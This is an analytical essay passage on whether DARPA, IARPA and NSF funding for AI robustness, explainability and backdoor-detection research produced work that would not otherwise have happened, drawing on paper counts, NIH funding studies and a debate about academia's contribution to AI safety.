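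In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge AI researchers to refuse military funding where they can and to seek support from civilian science agencies, trustworthy foundations and crowdfunding instead. They borrow the idea of an "implicated subject," someone who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without directly causing harm. They also recognize that a doctoral student has less freedom to refuse than a tenured professor, and that protesting can be riskier for international students.

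Their argument covers military AI research in general and doesn't separate work on robustness from work on targeting, which is a weakness if the two have different effects. Widder and colleagues studied what officials asked for, and they acknowledge that looking at the contracts the military awarded would deepen the analysis. An official's hope that trustworthy AI will speed up adoption isn't evidence that a particular research program sped it up.

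Defenders of the research can reply that militaries will field these systems anyway, so it is better if they work properly. Project Maven gives this some support, since the Pentagon continued the program after Google left, and the software company Palantir became a central contractor. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia see the episode as a partial success because the protest slowed Google's move toward military work.

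The funding calls also offer mixed evidence. Officials earlier refused to consider deep learning, which suggests that unreliability did hold back its use, as the critics would expect. But in more recent calls, officials treated AI as inevitable while still listing serious flaws. In a 2021 call, they predicted that autonomous systems would do many cybersecurity tasks within ten years, even though deep learning offered few guarantees about its behavior. If the military is now willing to use unreliable systems, fixing them is less likely to cause their use and more likely to prevent accidents.

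Research results also differ in whether they encourage or discourage the use of a system. A defense against stickers gives a commander one less reason to hesitate, but a testing tool like Armory can give a buyer grounds to reject a system. An explanation can have either effect. One that makes an operator doubt a wrong recommendation, for example, would prevent some actions.

Another reply is that the results are public. A hospital can use GARD's tools to test a model that reads scans, and a bank can use them on its fraud detector. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because other armies can download the same tools. But refusing Pentagon money may not be enough to keep research from the military either, since the Pentagon can read published papers that NSF paid for. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia would answer that funding also brings universities and the military closer together and makes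 it easier for people and knowledge to move between them.

Part of the disagreement is about values, which better data on reliability won't settle. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia believe that killing a person is always a profound harm, so a weapon that never hit the wrong target would still trouble them. Someone who accepts that a country may defend itself can see fewer mistaken strikes as a clear gain in safety.

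Data could settle whether this research leads to more use of weapons and whether it reduces mistakes overall. The most useful records would show how often the military delayed, restricted or canceled a system because a test or explanation exposed a fault, and how often a good result led commanders to use a system more widely or with less supervision. If bad results never lead the military to delay, restrict or cancel a system, the critics have a much stronger case. Researchers could also run an experiment in which only some operators get explanations, then measure whether those operators reject more bad recommendations or just approve all recommendations faster.

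Little of this is public. For example, there is no public account of a system that the Pentagon approved or rejected because of GARD's tools.

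## How much of this research would have happened anyway

The military's use of the results is mostly secret, but the papers are public, so the programs' contribution to science should be easier to work out. Agencies usually count the papers that acknowledge their funding. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* points out that this is a problem because scientists often need several grants at once, while program officers often link the research directly to their own grant. If a paper acknowledges funding from DARPA, NSF and a car company, all three can list it as a result.

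Even when a paper has only one sponsor, the researchers might have written it without that sponsor's money.

### From acknowledged papers to added papers

Suppose 100 papers thank a program. (These numbers are invented.) The researchers would have written 70 of them on other money. Another 10 displaced similar work. For example, a university group might have been planning the same defense and dropped it when a larger DARPA team got there first. That leaves:

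added papers = 100 − 70 − 10 = 20

Some of the program's 20 papers may only have come out sooner because of the funding. If other people would have published the ideas in eight of them 18 months later, the program's lasting contribution is the other 12. Having those eight early could still matter a great deal if someone needed a defense against attacks on an AI system in the meantime.

Only the first of these numbers is easy to measure:

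| Quantity | Example | How someone could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that thank the program | 100 | Count them, allowing for researchers who forget a sponsor or thank one that barely helped |
| Papers the researchers would have written anyway | 70 | Follow similar applicants who narrowly missed out on funding |
| Papers that displaced similar work | 10 | Track everyone in the subfield, including groups without a grant |
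| Papers that came out early | 8 | Look for cases where someone else later published the same idea independently |

DARPA may have the records to estimate how much of this research would have happened without its funding. Its officials rank the proposals, so the groups that narrowly missed funding would make a good comparison. But each program funded only about a dozen teams, so an analyst would have to combine many programs to get a reliable result. DARPA also doesn't publish its rankings.

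The answer also depends on what would have replaced the program. If DARPA had canceled GARD, it might have spent the money on a different AI program and funded some of the same professors. In that case, GARD changed what they studied but had little effect on the total amount of AI research.

### Methods that came before the programs

Many of the main ideas are older than the programs. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University used a deconvolutional network to see what an image classifier had learned. The network runs the activity of one unit in the classifier backward through the layers to produce a picture of the pattern that activated the unit. Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to find weaknesses in a leading classifier and build a better one.

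LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, appeared in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call for Explainable AI. It explains one prediction at a time. The software makes many altered copies of a picture, each with some patches hidden, and records the classifier's answer for each copy. It then fits a simple model, g, to those answers:

minimize over g: Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity of g

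Here z is an altered copy, f is the classifier's score, and π gives more weight to copies close to the original. If hiding the snow lowers the score for "wolf" from 0.9 to 0.3, while hiding the animal's head barely changes it, the snow gets a large weight and the head a small one. The user can see that the classifier is mostly detecting snow.

Other programs also followed existing research. In 2017, two years before the TrojAI call, researchers at New York University planted a backdoor triggered by a yellow square on a stop sign. Reluplex, an influential method for proving properties of neural networks with ReLUs, came out in early 2017, before Neema briefed applicants to Assured Autonomy. Lorenz (2024) gives a timeline of common attacks on image models that dates the fast gradient sign method to 2015, Carlini and Wagner's attack to 2017 and PGD to 2018. In its 2019 call for GARD, DARPA described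 a rapidly growing field.

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and listed the ten computer science papers that computer scientists in the field cited most. Four of the ten, including LIME and the paper by Zeiler and Fergus, came out before DARPA's call. The other six were public by the end of June 2017, when DARPA's teams had barely started. The list favors older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. Still, the field's basic methods didn't depend on the program.

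LIME would still exist without DARPA's Explainable AI program, but it might not if the military had funded no computer science at all. The LIME paper acknowledges support from the Office of Naval Research and a research center that DARPA helped to sponsor.

Chronology is also biased evidence, because DARPA's managers survey a field before they write a call and so will nearly always find earlier work to build on. That work shows that a program didn't start the subject, but it gives little idea of how quickly the subject would have developed without the program.

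### What the counts can show

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of research at major conferences, includes only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, but the number grew in later years. DARPA's program began in the middle of this growth. Jacovi found that explainability research outside computer science grew fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The first of these spurts came before DARPA's teams began work, so something else must have caused it, perhaps the spread of deep learning or Europe's new data law. Goodman and Flaxman's paper on that law is among the mathematics papers that explainability researchers in mathematics cite most.

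The numbers for adversarial examples are larger. Carlini (2018), in a reading list last updated in November 2019, linked to a collection of more than 1,000 papers on the subject. The collection had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. It grew by an average of about 180 papers a month. If each of GARD's roughly 15 partners had published 40 papers on the subject, those 600 papers would make up less than 5% of the increase.

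Researchers kept publishing on the subject after 2024, when GARD's funding was due to end. Waseda University continued the collection and found 2,806 more papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026, or about 240 a month. It chose them with software trained on the old collection, so this rate is only roughly comparable with the earlier rate. Still, there is no sign of the drop one would expect if the research had depended on GARD.

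Defense funding could still have a larger indirect effect, because a DARPA program can make a topic look respectable, and people without a contract may then start working on it. GARD offers a possible test because it covered deceptive inputs but excluded attacks that steal private data. An analyst could count the papers on each subject before and after 2019. If the number of papers on deceptive inputs started growing faster than the number on data theft only after GARD began, that would be some evidence that the program had an effect, though companies and other funders may also have cared more about one subject than the other.

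Acknowledgments could narrow things down further. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using funding data that a publication database had extracted mainly from the acknowledgments. For 2018 to 2022, they found:

| Funding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Public or nonprofit | 51% |
| Large technology companies | 10% |
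| None listed | 39% |

At the machine learning conferences, 53% of papers listed no funding. Some researchers leave out their sponsors, and Gnewuch and Ruas treat the funding data as a lower bound, so the figure doesn't establish that half of machine learning research would happen without grants. Company employees also have little reason to acknowledge their employer for their salaries, and universities pay professors and some students directly.

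The published totals don't separate DARPA or NSF from other public funders, or robustness from other topics. The underlying data are public, so someone could make these separations. That would give a good count of the papers that acknowledge the funding, which are the 100 in the example, but it wouldn't give the 70.

Citation counts also can't show how much of this research would have happened without the funding. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The funding may have improved the research, but companies may also have chosen groups that were already doing well.

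### Program budgets and other money

Total spending on AI was growing quickly when the programs began. ITIF (2021), citing economists at the OECD, reported that AI-related research funding from 13 public agencies in eight countries rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019, or about 17% a year. Even at its planned maximum of about $24 million a year, the Explainable AI program would have equaled less than 1% of the 2019 figure.

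GARD was similarly small within the Pentagon's own budget. The department requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, and $10 million for GARD. Most of the $1.8 billion was probably for building and testing systems, because basic and applied research together make up less than 10% of the department's research and development spending.

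Industry spends far more on AI research than the federal government does. The University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* puts all federal research and development on AI at well under $4 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $49 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2024.

Comparisons with total budgets can make a program look less important than it was, because a few million dollars can be most of the funding for a narrow topic. Companies, for example, spent very little of their money on testing explanations with drone operators or on defending speaker recognition. Finding out whether a program provided most of a topic's funding would require data on spending by topic, and even spending by program is hard to track. SCSP (2024), a US think tank, blames this on irregular budget cycles and a lack of standardized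 and timely reporting.

CSET found that the US government awarded a fairly constant number of AI grants each year over a recent five-year period, about 9% of all its grants, while the dollar amounts varied more. Defense agencies gave a larger share of their grants to industry than other agencies did, so university papers will not cover some of the research the Pentagon paid for.

### Causal studies of research funding

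Economists have better evidence on other kinds of research, particularly medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications and funds them in order of score until the budget runs out. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff are nearly identical, so a difference in what they do later is probably due to the money.

The study closest to the "70" in the example is a 2011 paper by the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, which compared NIH applicants on either side of the funding cutoff. Winning a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. The effect was probably small partly because many of the unsuccessful applicants found other money. By this measure, most of the winners' papers would have appeared anyway. However, the estimate covers everything a scientist published, including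 papers the grant didn't support, and it applies to borderline applicants. A group that wins grants easily might have even less trouble finding other support.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used the same funding line to study whole areas of research. Suppose ten applications on the role of cell signaling in cancer score close to the line. By chance, about five would get funded. If seven do, the area gets two extra grants for reasons unrelated to how promising it is. The study measured whether areas with such extra grants later led to more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

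"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.7 private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The count included related company patents even when they didn't cite NIH research, so the total wouldn't have risen if public money had merely replaced work that companies would have done. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one that NIH had funded, so an analyst who looked only within the original topic would have missed them.

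That result is encouraging for public research in general, but it's hard to apply to GARD or TrojAI. Drug companies rely on patents, while AI researchers mostly publish papers and release code. NIH is also the largest funder of medical research in the world, whereas DARPA's robustness programs were small compared with what technology companies could spend. The result also concerns what companies do with public science, not whether the scientists needed that particular grant.

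A third study, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, shows how much depends on what counts as a link. Clancy and three co-authors identified the lowest-scoring 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller NIH would probably have cut, and looked for connections to drugs approved since 2000. Only 14 drugs had patents that directly acknowledged one of these grants, but more than half of all the drugs studied had patents citing at least one paper that the grants had funded. These connections don't show how many of the drugs would be missing today without the grants, because a scientist who lost a grant might have found another, and a company might have reached the same drug using different papers.

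Myers studied how hard it is to change what scientists work on. He compared NIH's calls on particular topics with the earlier work of scientists who might have applied, then estimated how they weighed the money against having to change direction. His model allowed for scientists deciding whether to apply based partly on who else was likely to. In a 2018 version, he estimated that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, which he considered a small change, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

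Scientists' familiarity with a topic affected whether they applied for funding far more than the money did. Being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

If AI researchers behave like this, a DARPA call mostly attracts people who already work on something similar, and a large share of their papers would have appeared anyway. By Myers's estimate, an Explainable AI team's budget, at most about $2 million a year and usually divided among several research groups, wouldn't get many of them to change their topics very much. Machine learning researchers may be cheaper to redirect, though. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and years of training, while someone who studies image classifiers can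 start attacking them on the same computers. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

Only one of these studies covers defense research, and it is about small companies. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of US Air Force competition. In conventional ones, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open ones, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the economists compared companies ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an award. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

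| Effect of winning | Open competition | Conventional competition |
|---|---|---|
| Later defense contract outside the program | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same program | No effect | More likely |

Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, which suggests that the difference wasn't only because open competitions attracted younger companies with fewer defense contracts. Among conventional competitions, awards on vaguer topics increased patents more.

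A sponsor who specifies exactly what to build may therefore get less innovation and more companies that keep returning for the same kind of contract. DARPA's university programs fall between the two designs. In the GARD call, the agency specified the problem, the score and even the kinds of data, but left the method to the researchers. The economists also measured outcomes that matter to a business, and a professor who builds a free testing tool may never file a patent or raise venture capital. A specified topic may be worth funding because investors aren't interested in it.

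### Outputs that probably needed a sponsor

The programs probably just added more papers to several subjects that already had many and were growing, such as new heat maps for image classifiers, defenses against small changes to every pixel, and faster ways to verify small networks. Each had active researchers, well-known methods and a place at major conferences before the programs began. Many students wrote papers on these subjects, each of which could be studied with one good computer.

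Large user studies are less likely to have happened without DARPA's program, because most researchers in the field skip them. LIME's developers tested it on people before the program began, though. They showed 27 graduate students a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it at first, and only three did after seeing the explanations. The experiment was useful but far smaller than the program's user studies, which had 12,700 participants.

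Other researchers would certainly have run some user studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of a single technique, saliency maps, from 52 publications, mostly from after 2020. In about half of the publications, the user study was the main contribution, while in the rest it was a secondary test of a new method. Those 52 publications alone equal about 40% of the 128 papers with human testing that Suh and colleagues found for the whole field, another sign that their count is too low. The program's real contribution was probably to make 11 teams that mostly build software run experiments with psychologists over four years.

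Something like the image part of Armory, GARD's shared testbed, would probably exist without the program. Researchers already had public software for attacking image models, including CleverHans from 2016 and Foolbox from 2017, and university researchers started RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, in 2020. Armory's tests for sound, video and printed patches would be less likely to exist without GARD, because there was much less research in those areas.

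TrojAI's contest may be the strongest candidate for research that would not have happened without government funding. Few professors could afford to train thousands of models, and none could earn promotion by scoring other people's detectors for more than four years. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 backdoor contest, was held without an intelligence agency, but it came two years after TrojAI's first round, and its organizers may have borrowed the idea. If so, IARPA may deserve some credit for the second contest as well.

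Assured Autonomy gave university researchers access to vehicles they couldn't have bought. Johnson's group would very likely have built a verifier without DARPA, since the problem was already popular. The group seems much less likely to have obtained sonar data from a defense company's underwater vehicle without the program.

In all these cases, there is a plausible reason why nobody else would have done the work, but that is weaker evidence than a comparison with groups that didn't get the money. Work that depended on the sponsor also isn't necessarily valuable. For example, nobody else would have written the Explainable AI program's computational model of explanation, but it was left unfinished.

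### Whether academia needs safety-minded funders

People who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI have argued over a similar question. Many of them belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and have often supported AI safety because so few people worked on it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay by a doctoral student, argues that they overlooked thousands of academics who do relevant work for other reasons.

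The essay estimates the relevant share of academic AI research like this:

share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that studies the safety of current systems. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with current safety. SL is the part of current safety research that also helps with controlling very advanced AI.

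The essay's estimated range for AI researchers in computer science includes 90,000 academics. If C is 80%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are each 10% (these percentages are invented), the share is 0.8% + 0.5% = 1.3%, or 1,170 people. The essay assumes that such work is 80% less useful than research aimed directly at the problem, so these people are equivalent to 234 full-time safety researchers. By one of the essay's counts, 37 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, worked on safety full-time.

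If SL is only 1%, however, the 234 falls to 23, and the academics' contribution is smaller than that of the 37. SL is the hardest of these numbers to measure because very advanced AI didn't exist in 2020. The essay describes its range of estimates as very wide.

It also gives examples of useful research from outside the movement, such as adversarial training and learning a person's goals by watching their behavior. Robustness and transparency are among its clearest examples of work that improves current systems and may also help with later ones. On this view, much of the research DARPA funded contributed to safety, whatever the agency's motives.

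One critic in the comments put about a 30% chance on the essay being roughly right, but thought alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to solve other problems wouldn't help much with its core. This commenter credited researchers in the movement with about 70% of the field's work by value, and said that two of the movement's contributions from 2019 alone seemed more important than the nine academic ones the essay listed from about two decades. The essay's author answered that the nine were just examples, but agreed that measuring value would be better than counting researchers.

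Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because many people at universities study animals. Some of that research is useful to campaigners, but that doesn't mean the animals are getting much help. A third expected general AI research to help alignment less over time, because a growing field splits into more branches, and a smaller share of new work will be relevant to any one problem unless people deliberately work on it.

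NSF's program on safe learning systems partly supports the critics, because most of its projects did not address large models or misaligned goals even with safety-minded donors involved. Academics choosing their own topics might have done even less of that work. But the program also fits the essay's argument, since the field was already working on machine safety before the donors joined.

The essay is about what academia would do without funders who worry about advanced AI, not what it would do without DARPA, IARPA and NSF. Robustness research that seems to need no money from effective altruists may depend on a Pentagon contract. If the Pentagon lost interest, those donors might have to pay for the research themselves.

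The essay predicted that academia would do more safety research as AI became more capable, because dangerous products would expose companies to lawsuits and prominent scientists were taking the subject seriously. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data through 2023, reports that safety research grew rapidly, especially that year, but was still a tiny part of AI research. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* concludes from the same trend that "academic-style" safety research will be less neglected, so a doctorate in it may add less than before.

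If this is right, a new program on a popular safety topic will probably lead to less extra research than it would have a few years earlier. The critics could agree and still want funding for problems that academics find hard to publish on. More papers alone wouldn't answer their objection that too little of the work addressed the core of alignment.
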